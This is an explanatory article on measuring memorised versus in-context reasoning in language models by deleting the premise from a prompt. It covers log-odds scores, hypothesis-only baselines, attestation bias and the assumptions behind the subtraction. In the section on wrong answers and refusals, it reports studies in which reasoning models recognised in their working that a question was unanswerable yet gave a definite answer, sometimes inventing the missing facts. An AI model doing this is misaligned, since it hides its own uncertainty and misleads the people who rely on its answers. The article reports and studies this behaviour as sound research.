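# Separating memorised knowledge from in-context reasoning in language models by removing the premise from a prompt

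## What is compared when a premise is removed from a prompt?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by estimating how likely each possible next word is. Its answer to a question is the continuation it produces. The model can answer correctly because it learned the relevant fact from the large body of text it was trained on, or because the fact is in the prompt, the text a user types in, and the model only has to work out what follows from it. The answer looks the same in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to ask the same question with and without the part of the prompt that states the fact, and attribute any change in the answer to reasoning from that fact.

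### How a model arrives at a next word

Language models operate on tokens, which *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines as words or parts of words. They output a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", a model trained on ordinary English puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the small remainder over tens of thousands of other tokens. To write a longer answer, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text and predicts again, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. That textbook uses "word" and "token" interchangeably, and the difference rarely matters for short, common words like "teacher".

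*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, writes the probability of the next token as conditional on the entire preceding sequence. A sentence at the top of a prompt can therefore raise or lower the probability of a word at the bottom. The size of this effect can be measured by deleting the sentence, running the model again, and comparing the word's probability in the two runs.

A language model turns a sequence into probabilities using its weights (or parameters), which are numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) uses the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model acquires in training and holds in these weights. A plainer term is "memorised knowledge", meaning whatever the weights contribute to an answer without help from the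 premise.

That store is large but finite. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity with random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can do well on it only by storing it. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts, and uses a range of 2 to 4. If the 3.6 figure held for a model with seven billion parameters, larger than any that Morris and colleagues trained, its weights could hold about 25 billion bits, or a little over three gigabytes. That is far less than the text such a model trains on, so the weights can't store all of it word for word, and much of what they hold must be regularities,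 such as which jobs are common, which words tend to follow "works as a", and what colleagues usually have in common.

Two runs of the same model on different prompts use identical weights. If the experimenter reads the output probabilities directly, instead of letting the model pick words at random from them, chance has no effect on the result, so any difference between the runs comes from the prompts. The comparison is attractive because it is a controlled experiment with one change, and it needs access only to the model's output probabilities.

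### The two runs

*Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed formal version of this comparison. It divides a prompt into a premise and a question. The premise supplies information that the question is meant to depend on. The question is the rest of the prompt, which stays the same when the premise is removed. In one example, the premise is "Caren works as a teacher" and the question is "Emily is the colleague of Caren. Emily works as a". The question is an unfinished statement because language models continue text, and the model's next word serves as the answer.

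Lou and colleagues wrote ten prompts of this kind, and some of the others require a different kind of step. In one, the premise is that a train journey from Greece to Paris takes three days. In the question, Michael leaves on a Friday, and the text stops just before the day he arrives. In another prompt, the premise is that Kate studies English, and the question is about James, who studies the same subject.

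The full run is the model's output on the premise plus the question, and the no-premise run is its output on the question alone. The comparison uses the probability of the same target word in both runs. Lou and colleagues use the correct answer to the complete prompt as the target, which is "teacher" in Emily's case. The target need not be the word the model would produce. Without the premise, the most likely continuation might be "nurse" or "lawyer", but the comparison would still use the probability of "teacher".

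They then convert that probability, p, into a log-odds score:

log-odds score = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds. A probability of 0.90 means odds of nine to one, and 0.05 means odds of one to nineteen. Taking the logarithm puts an even chance at zero, more likely words above it and less likely words below it. A probability of 0.90 can rise by at most 0.10, whereas log-odds have no upper or lower limit. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which traces a model's statement back to the sentences of the prompt that led to it, uses the same scale for this reason. It fits a simple additive model to the effects of deleting sentences, which is awkward to do with a quantity confined between 0 and 1.

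With the score in hand, the split itself takes two lines:

memory = score in the no-premise run

in-context reasoning = score in the full run − score in the no-premise run

The labels come from Lou and colleagues, who assume that the question can only be answered by reasoning from the premise. On that assumption, a model that sees only the question must be drawing on memory, and whatever the premise adds must be reasoning, that is, deriving an answer from information in the prompt. A more neutral name for the second quantity is the premise effect, which describes the subtraction without saying what caused the change. Lou and colleagues start from this two-line split and then break both quantities into contributions from particular groups of words, which they call interactions.

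### The example in numbers

The figures in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones. All three cases use "teacher" as the target word.

| Case | p, no-premise run | p, full run | Score, no-premise run | Score, full run | Premise effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise: "Caren works as a teacher" | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.94 | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Same premise, but the question places Emily and Caren at a primary school | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 0.81 |
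| Premise: "Caren works as a nurse" | 0.05 | 0.02 | −2.94 | −3.89 | −0.95 |

In the first case, the model gives "teacher" a probability of 5% with only the question and 90% with the premise added. The odds rise from 1/19 to 9, a factor of 171, whose natural logarithm is 5.14. Lou and colleagues interpret 5.14 as the contribution of in-context reasoning and −2.94, the log odds without the premise, as the contribution of memory. Together they add up to the full score of 2.20.

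The contribution from memory can be negative even when the weights contain relevant knowledge. A score of zero means a 50% probability, and hardly any word reaches that before the model has specific information to use. If a model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each would score about −10.8. "Teacher" scores much higher, at −2.94, presumably because it is a common job and the sentence calls for a job.

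In the second case, "teacher" also ends at 0.90, so the first two cases look the same in the full run. But here the question alone accounts for most of this prediction, since people who work at primary schools are mostly teachers, and the premise adds only 0.81. In the third case, the premise says that Caren is a nurse, which lowers "teacher" and makes the premise effect negative. A model that reasons well from this premise should lower its estimate for "teacher", so the negative number results from the choice of target rather than from bad reasoning.

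### Why researchers want the split

Suppose a law firm gives a model a contract signed last week, too recent to be in its training text, and asks which party pays for storage. If the model works from the document, its answer should be as good as its reading of the document. If it relies on memorised knowledge, it may give the clause that such contracts usually contain. That answer will often be right, but it will be wrong when the contract has unusual terms, which is when the firm most needs a correct answer. A test on familiar contracts would not show which of the two the model is doing. Someone about to rely on a model therefore wants to know both how accurate it is and whether its answers will still be correct when the facts in the prompt are new.

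Some evidence supports this worry. In a keynote on her group's research, Augenstein points to studies in which models often ignored the supplied text when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests the worry more directly. It pairs questions about well-known Wikipedia topics with copies in which invented people, places, dates and numbers replace the real ones, while the reasoning steps stay the same. On questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed along with the names, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 percentage points. Familiarity with the facts therefore helped the models, even though every answer could be worked out from the document. The effect was moderate, however, and the models kept most of their performance, which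 would be hard to explain if they had only been reciting memorised answers.

The other motive concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. Many are public, and copies end up in training data. Augenstein concludes from this contamination that models trained on the test need not reason, because they can recall the answers. Recall could therefore explain a high score, but finding out whether it does in a given case takes a further test.

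*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) studies models that normally write out their working before they answer. The experimenters cut that working short to see how much of it the models needed. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, models sometimes gave the correct answer with no written working. They might have computed the answer internally or memorised the solution during training. The score would be the same in either case, so the experimenters altered the problems and checked whether the answers changed to match.

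Removing the premise takes less work than rewriting a whole test, and researchers still use this check widely, under various names. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (October 2026) uses passages that contradict what models have learned about the world. It asks the question without the passage to find out what a model would answer from its weights, then compares that answer with the one the passage supports. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests factual questions about public companies and uses accuracy with no supplied text as a proxy for parametric knowledge. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents and puts them into the prompt, so the fetched document serves as the premise.

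The same two-run design can also be used to study memorisation instead of reasoning. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) examines the leaking of memorised text. It gives a model the opening of a passage of web text, of the kind on which models train, and measures the probability of the original continuation, first with nothing before the opening and then with a document added there. The added document is not a premise from which anything follows, but its effect could be calculated in the same way, by subtracting the score without it from the score with it.

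The subtraction gives a number for any model, any target word and any text chosen as the premise, so getting a number does not by itself show that the subtraction measures reasoning.

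## What does an answer given without the premise show?

Lou and colleagues call the score in the no-premise run "memory". That label is often wrong, because a model that sees only the question can have more than memorised facts to go on. Researchers learned this before large language models were in wide use, while looking for faults in test data.

### Classifiers that never see the premise

The test data was for natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first. Most datasets use three labels: entailment (it follows), contradiction (the premise rules it out) and neutral (neither). If the premise is "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", then "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment and "There are two women in the living room" is a contradiction. The hypothesis corresponds to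 the question in a prompt, and a system should not be able to pick the label from the hypothesis alone.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether labels could be predicted without the premise. They took a type of neural network that was then common for this task, removed the half that processed the premise, and trained the rest to predict labels from hypotheses, separately for each of ten datasets. They compared each classifier's accuracy on new examples with the majority baseline, the accuracy of giving every example the most common label.

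| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled from older annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
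| DPR | Sentences with a pronoun replaced | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SNLI, one of the largest and most popular, it scored twice as high as the baseline. On SPR, it also beat the best published result for systems given both sentences, which was 80.6%.

The cues available to the hypothesis-only classifier differed between datasets. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Captions mostly describe people doing things, and a quick way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is doing it. In the hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. In another dataset, FN+, the non-entailed hypotheses were made by swapping a word for one that didn't fit, which often broke the grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier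 correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can correctly label the SPR hypotheses "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without a premise. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from the other cases because it draws on knowledge of the world, not on an accident of how someone built the dataset. Their study, the first large one of answers given without a premise, therefore found two different sources for such answers.

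A score no better than the baseline also doesn't show that a dataset's premises are needed. A typical DPR premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", with the hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". The hypothesis repeats everything in the premise, so a reader who knows a little about dogs can answer without seeing the premise. The classifier still did no better than chance, which shows only that this particular classifier couldn't predict the answers from the hypotheses.

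Using language models to write test data has not removed the problem. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written SNLI. GPT-4 often contradicted captions with the phrase "swimming in a pool", which occurs more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training pairs it generated.

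A related test from the same period replaces each premise with a wrong one. In *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) trained systems on complete SNLI pairs, then shuffled the premises at test time and scored the answers against the original labels. A system that judged only how the two sentences relate should get about a third of these right, because the old label is unrelated to the new pair. Accuracy fell from 70% to 50% for a network that encodes each sentence separately, and from 88% to 40.5% for ESIM, a stronger system that models how the two sentences interact. Both systems therefore based some of their answers on the hypothesis alone, the weaker one more so. Unlike a hypothesis-only classifier, this test examines the finished system itself, on the kind of input it was trained on.

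### Asking a model whose weights are fixed

A hypothesis-only classifier learns the task from thousands of labelled hypotheses, so when it beats the baseline, some regularity in that dataset must connect hypotheses to labels. When an experimenter instead prompts a language model without the premise, the result is mainly evidence about the model, not the dataset. The experimenter doesn't train the model on the labels, so unless the dataset leaked into its training text, a correct answer has to come from what the weights already held or from the wording of the prompt.

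The two aren't perfectly separate. The classifier of Poliak and colleagues represented words with vectors that other researchers had derived from 840 billion tokens of web text, so it began with some information from that text. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, speculate that remembered facts may have helped such classifiers too.

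McKenna and colleagues tested whether a fixed model accepts a conclusion because it has memorised the conclusion as true, whatever the premise says. They call this attestation bias, and they looked for it in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, consists of pairs of short sentences that mention the same two things and differ only in the relation between them. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse doesn't hold.

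To find out what a model remembered, they showed it the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. The prompt began with three worked examples: Google bought YouTube (true), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees (unknown) and the sun rises from the west (false). If the model chose "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested. This is effectively a no-premise run, although it records the model's answer about a whole sentence rather than the probability of a word.

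Next, to create pairs in which the premise did not support the hypothesis, they kept the names in the premise and replaced the relation with a random one that took the same kinds of names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails that he is a politician from Texas, became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not. Random replacement sometimes produces an entailment, so they inspected the new pairs by hand and judged 86.6% to be non-entailing, 3.8% undecided and 9.6% true entailments.

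A model that reasoned from the premise should have rejected nearly all of these pairs. Instead, LLaMA was 1.9 times, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times as likely to wrongly affirm an entailment when the hypothesis was attested as when it was not. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 41.3% for attested hypotheses and 18.8% for the others. Accidental entailments could explain a gap that large only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses. McKenna and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true. Both rates fell slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%, and the gap between them hardly changed.

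A sceptic could say that attested sentences differ from unattested ones in other ways; they may simply sound more plausible. A further experiment speaks to this. McKenna and colleagues replaced the names in the original pairs with other names of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged but produces a sentence that probably no one has written before. GPT-3.5 had recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names. With random common names it recognised 55.3%, and with placeholders such as "location X" 75.7%. The other two models also lost ground in both conditions, though LLaMA barely did with placeholders. Names seem to work as a key that retrieves what the model has stored, and without the right key the models affirmed fewer inferences that they should have affirmed. (McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, towards conclusions worded in commoner terms than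 the premise, which is a learned pattern and not a remembered fact.)

To measure the effect on performance, McKenna and colleagues split the test set by whether attestation matched the correct label. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the conclusion is also a known fact, so a model that relies on memory gets the pair right. If the pair is reversed, the conclusion "Google bought YouTube" is still a known fact, but it doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube". On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where relying on memory gives the correct label and 10.8 on pairs where it gives the wrong one.

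Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, repeated the split with newer models and no worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3-70B scored 81.08 on one half of the test and 0.01 on the other, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 82.04 and 0.00. These results look worse than the originals, but most of Llama-3's gap remained when Liu and colleagues replaced the names with types, which leaves no particular fact to remember. It still scored 70.25 and 2.41, whereas in the earlier study the same replacement shrank LLaMA-65B's gap from 57 points to 18. For the newer models, then, much of the gap must come from something other than memory of particular facts, perhaps from conclusions that sound likely whoever they are about. The random-premise result is therefore better evidence of attestation bias than the split is.

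All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact ratios can't be assumed to hold for current ones. Work by Tighidet and colleagues using invented names suggests that familiar facts still helped models moderately in 2026.

### Correct answers that aren't recalled facts

The label "memory" fits attestation best, because the model has stored the conclusion. A model can also answer correctly without the premise for several other reasons.

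A model that answers correctly without the premise may have guessed. In the train prompt of Lou and colleagues, a model that isn't told how long Michael's journey takes can still predict that the next word is a day of the week. If it spreads its probability evenly over the seven days, the right one, "Monday", gets one seventh, which is a log-odds score of −1.79. The weights hold no fact about Michael or Emily, yet this score is well above the −2.94 for "teacher" in the invented figures for Emily, only because there are fewer days than jobs.

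The form of the question can also favour one answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models the same questions in two forms, one requiring a yes or no and the other a choice between two options that stated the same possibilities in full. The models leaned more towards the negative answer when they had to say the word "No", most strongly on questions about which they seemed to lack the relevant knowledge. If an experimenter removes the premise from a yes–no question whose correct answer is "No", the model may well answer correctly because it knows nothing about the subject and so leans towards "No". The two-run split would record this as memory.

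Flaws in the test data can also help a prompted model, though less directly than training on the labels does. The worked examples in a prompt may reveal a pattern, or the training text may have included the dataset. Exposure to a different dataset can also help. When Proebsting and Poliak trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI, it scored 88% on GPT-4's version, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Many writers, human and machine, share habits such as contradicting a caption by saying that someone is asleep, and a model that has learned these habits from one test can use them on another. Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. Poliak and colleagues describe a test in which a system reads a short story and picks the right ending from two candidates. Other researchers had reached the best published score on it using only the writing style of the endings, without the story.

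The strongest reason to doubt the label "memorised" is that a model can infer the answer from the question's own text. For example, suppose the question is "James is the son of John. Mary is the mother of", the premise is that John and Mary are married, and the target word is "James". Removing the premise removes the link between Mary and John but leaves James in the text. The prompt still contains a sentence about a parent and a child, followed by the start of another that calls for a child's name. James is the only child mentioned, so "James" is an easy continuation.

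As an invented example, suppose the model gives "James" a probability of 0.01 (a score of −4.60) after "Mary is the mother of" alone. Restoring the sentence about John raises the probability to 0.60 (0.41), and adding the premise as well raises it to 0.90 (2.20). The two-run split would attribute 0.41 to memory and 1.79 to in-context reasoning. But this James was not in the model's training data, so the rise of 5.0 from −4.60 to 0.41 comes from the prompt. Working out who Mary's child might be from a sentence in the prompt is in-context reasoning by the definition Lou and colleagues use. The subtraction counts it as memory because it also occurs in the run without the premise.

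An easy way to check this is to change "James" to "Tobias" in the question and run it again without the premise. If the model now predicts "Tobias", it copied the name from the question, since a remembered fact about a real James would be less likely to change with the edit. This check wouldn't help with the train prompt, where the answer isn't in the question and the model can only guess among the days.

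An answer given without the premise is good evidence of recall only when it is hard to guess and nothing in the question suggests it. If a model still gives the original total of a long arithmetic problem after one of the numbers is deleted, it has very likely seen the problem before.

### Wrong answers and refusals

Without the premise, the model often answers wrongly or declines to answer. This doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks the knowledge, but Song and colleagues classify the knowledge as absent when the model replies "I don't know" or "Unanswerable".

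Research on questions with a missing premise gives good reason to doubt that step. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such a question exactly. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one taken out. The question is missing a premise if

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

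Under this definition, the full set of premises allows exactly one answer and the reduced set does not. The train prompt meets it, but the prompt about Emily and Caren doesn't, because colleagues can have different jobs, so "teacher" doesn't strictly follow even with the premise included.

Fan and colleagues made 582 questions of this kind from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They deleted one numerical condition from each problem and checked by hand that it could no longer be solved. They then gave the questions to ordinary chat models and to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The right response is to abstain, by pointing out the gap or asking for the missing number. GPT-4o judged which responses did this.

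| Model | Type | Length, complete question (tokens) | Length, condition deleted (tokens) | Abstained, condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Chat | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

Most of the reasoning models wrote far more and abstained less, even though their working shows they had noticed that the problem might be unsolvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed this doubt in the working of 95.5% of its responses, on average by the second step, but usually produced an answer anyway. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly (2025)* similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognise whether a problem is solvable but fail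 to say so in the answer.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come even closer to a no-premise run in *AbstentionBench*. For three mathematics and science tests, they deleted everything before the final question. They also took two reasoning models that other developers had made by further training chat models, and compared each with its original chat model across all 20 datasets in the benchmark. The further training reduced abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often made up the missing context and then gave a definite answer, even when their working expressed uncertainty.

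The two models in each pair in that comparison share a common origin. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning is unlikely to have added or removed many facts, yet it changed how often the model declined to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models declined more often when the prompt began with a carefully worded instruction, which can't delete anything from the weights. Whether a model declines therefore depends on how its developers trained it to behave and what the prompt asks for, as well as on what it knows.

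Newer models, at least the smaller ones, show the same pattern. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned the models that information might be missing, and on average about the first quarter of their reasoning was enough to identify the gap. They still abstained less reliably than the human participants in a companion experiment. Tsvilodub and colleagues raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average in several models by rewarding them during training for deciding early whether the question could be answered. These models could still answer complete questions, so here too the refusal rate changed with no sign that the models had forgotten anything.

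A reasoning model that lacks the premise may write a made-up substitute into its working, such as a typical distance or price, and then reason from that. This also complicates the comparison between runs with and without the premise. The resulting answer combines memory of what is typical with ordinary reasoning from text, so it would be wrong to call it all memory.

Refusals can also distort the log-odds score even when none appears in the output. Suppose that in the no-premise run a chat model puts 90% of its probability on words that open a refusal, such as "I" in "I don't know", and half of the remaining 10% on "teacher". The probability of "teacher" is then 0.05 and its score is −2.94, as in the earlier example, but this model says "teacher" half the time when it does answer. Adding the premise removes the reason to refuse and raises the probability of "teacher" to 0.90, so the premise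 effect is 5.14. If the model had never been inclined to refuse, the effect would have been 2.20, so the other 2.94 comes from the model switching from refusing to answering.

An experimenter can better test whether the fact is in the weights by comparing the target's probability with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "teacher" with "lawyer", because a tendency to refuse lowers both. Experiments on factual recall in 2026 found that some small models failed to produce a fact but still gave it a higher probability than a distractor.

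## What must be true for the difference to measure in-context reasoning?

Researchers compared a model's output with and without part of its input before anyone did this with prompts. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 methods of explaining a model that work this way. They point out that these methods apply the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which holds that if two cases differ in only one circumstance and an effect occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is the cause or part of it. Anyone using such a method has to choose how to remove the part, what to measure in the output and how to summarise the result. The two-run comparison deletes the premise, measures the log-odds score of the target word and subtracts one score from the other.

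Only the premise differs between the two runs, so by Mill's method it must have caused any change in the score, but the method does not show how. To attribute the change to in-context reasoning, the experimenter has to make four further assumptions, each of which fails for some prompts.

| Assumption | Premise | Question | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The question cannot be answered without the premise | Berlin is the capital of Germany. | The capital of Germany is | Berlin |
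| 2. The shortened prompt is still a sensible input that asks the same thing | Emily is fishing in the river. | She is near the bank, waiting for a | bite |
| 3. Memory contributes the same amount in both runs | The capital of France is Paris. | The capital of Germany is | Berlin |
| 4. Everything the premise changes is reasoning | Caren works as a teacher. | Emily has never met Caren. Emily works as a | teacher |

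A model that knows Germany's capital can answer the first prompt with or without the premise, so the premise effect may be small even if the model reads the premise well. This assumption also fails when the question reveals the answer, as it did with "James".

In the fishing prompt, deleting the premise leaves "She" with nobody to refer to and makes "bank" more likely to mean a place that keeps money. The no-premise run then scores "bite" in a different situation, so it is a poor baseline for the original question. A more common example is a test question that begins "According to the passage above". If the experimenter deletes the passage, a chat model may reply that there is no passage.

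The sentence about Paris neither states nor implies anything about Germany's capital, so the model has to get "Berlin" from its weights. The sentence can still help, because it shows that the blank calls for a city and not for a word such as "beautiful". Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, placed various sentences before this question and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a probability. The sentence about France raised it by 1.8. (A word's log-odds score also depends on the logits of its competitors, so the two measures needn't change by the same amount.)

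In the last prompt, Emily has never met the person whose job is given, so nothing about her own job follows from it. "Teacher" will probably still become more likely, because models tend to favour words that have already occurred in the prompt. Attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones, and Kukreja and colleagues found some that copy words from a preceding sentence even when nothing in the question matches it. The subtraction counts any such rise as reasoning. The same assumption faces a harder problem, which is whether the model's learned reasoning patterns should themselves count as reasoning.

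### The algebra of the difference

Suppose memory contributes m to the target's score without the premise and m′ with it, and reasoning from the premise contributes r. Then:

no-premise run = m

full run = m′ + r

premise effect = r + (m′ − m)

The premise effect equals r only if m′ = m. In the invented figures for Emily and Caren, the effect was 5.14. Reasoning could have contributed all of that, or 3.14 if the premise also raised memory's contribution by 2, or 7.14 if the premise lowered memory's contribution by 2. The two runs would give the same scores in all three cases, so they can't show which one is true.

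Testing more prompts doesn't solve this. The average effect over a thousand prompts is the average of r plus the average of m′ − m, and there is no reason to expect the second average to be zero. If premises about a topic generally help a model recall facts about it, m′ − m has the same sign for nearly every prompt.

The other three assumptions remove other terms. Let r₀ be any reasoning from the question's own words in the no-premise run, d the distortion that comes from a strange or altered prompt, and c any change in the full run that comes from copying or something else that isn't reasoning. If r now covers all the reasoning in the full run, then:

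no-premise run = m + r₀ + d

full run = m′ + r + c

premise effect = r + (m′ − m) + c − r₀ − d

The assumptions are that r₀, d and c are zero and that m′ equals m. The errors from violating them can be positive or negative and can partly cancel, so a plausible premise effect is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

Even this longer version treats memory and reasoning as separate amounts that add up to the score, which is often wrong. Sometimes either one would be enough to produce the answer, and sometimes the model needs both.

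### Comparing models with and without the fact

We can see how memory and the premise combine by comparing two hypothetical versions of a model that differ only in whether their weights contain the relevant fact. Running each version with and without the premise gives four scores. In each score's label, the first digit is 1 if the model has the memory and the second is 1 if the prompt contains the premise, so y10 is the score with memory only. The figures below are invented.

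| Case | Neither (y00) | Memory only (y10) | Premise only (y01) | Both (y11) | Premise effect with memory | Premise effect without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | −4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Redundant | −4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Complementary | −4 | −4 | −4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

Scores of −4, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 88% and 95%. An ordinary two-run comparison on a model that knows the fact gives only y10 and y11. The other two scores come from a model that the experimenter usually doesn't have.

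When the effects are separate, this doesn't matter, because the premise adds 6 whether or not the model has the memory. In the redundant case, the premise and the weights supply the same information, as when the prompt states that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The memory alone gives a score of 2, so restoring the premise adds only 1. It would add 6 for a model without the memory. An experimenter who sees an effect of 1 might conclude that the model hardly uses the premise, even though the model could use it well without the memory.

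In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) produced this kind of overlap on purpose. They trained three models further on cybersecurity texts, then put passages from those texts into prompts alongside passages the models had not been trained on. Three methods scored each passage by how removing it affected the probability of the response. These scores tended to be lower after the extra training, so a low score could mean either that the passage was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. When Trinh and colleagues used the scores to guess which passages the model had learned, they were correct about half the time, no better than chance.

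The complementary case is the prompt "Anna lives in the capital of France. Anna lives in the city of", with "Paris" as the target and the first sentence as the premise. To answer, a model needs both the premise and the memorised fact that Paris is the capital of France. For a model that has memorised the fact, adding the premise raises the score from −4 to 3. Under Lou and colleagues' split, this whole effect of 7 would count as in-context reasoning, although it would have been zero without the memorised fact. In the algebra above, the fact is in the weights during both runs but contributes to the score only when the premise is present, so m′ is greater than m.

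The interaction term measures how far each case departs from simple addition:

interaction term = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

The interaction term is the premise effect in a model with the memory minus the premise effect in a model without it. In the redundant case it is 3 − 2 − 2 + (−4) = −5, and in the complementary case it is 3 − (−4) − (−4) + (−4) = 7. It is zero when the effects are separate. A negative term means that memory and the premise partly replace each other, and a positive one means that each makes the other more useful. The AND interactions of Lou and colleagues use essentially the same formula for two words, with the presence or absence of each word in place of memory and premise.

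Covert and colleagues report that the Shapley value is the most popular way to summarise the effects of removal. However, it gives the same result in the redundant and complementary cases. This rule from game theory divides the total effect among the factors by averaging each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. With two factors, the premise gets the average of its effect with the memory and its effect without it. That is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 in the redundant case and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 in the complementary case. Memory also gets 3.5 in both. The Shapley value therefore doesn't show how much the model needs the premise when it already has the memory, which is what an experimenter would most want to know.

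Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that their additive model of sentence effects often predicts the results of deleting sentences from a prompt quite well. This is some evidence that the effects of sentences add together, but the language model's weights stayed the same in all their runs, so it doesn't show how a sentence combines with what the language model remembers.

### When removal produces an unfamiliar input

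The four scores are useful only if the runs without the premise are fair baselines, which depends on how the experimenter removes the premise. Covert and colleagues note that most models require all of their inputs, so the experimenter has to replace a removed input with something else. An image classifier, for example, needs a value for every pixel. The altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output may then change because the image is strange, not because information is missing.

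Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained the same type of network from scratch on images altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels were enough to label most of the images, so most of the original drop must have come from the altered images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from lost information.

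The retrained network is a different model, however, and may use pixels that the original ignored. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to the argument on similar grounds in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They say that if changing the input of one fixed model changes its output, the change in the input was undoubtedly the cause. A model trained so that the altered inputs were familiar would be a different model.

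Their own objection to unfamiliar inputs is that a model has not learned how to treat them, so its output depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose a developer trains a model to label single words as positive or negative, and an experimenter then "removes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder. The model never saw the placeholder while learning the task, so its output for the placeholder is little evidence of what it learned. But every measurement of a word's importance compares the output for the word with that arbitrary output. People expect such a measurement to reflect what the model learned from its data, but here it partly reflects those accidents.

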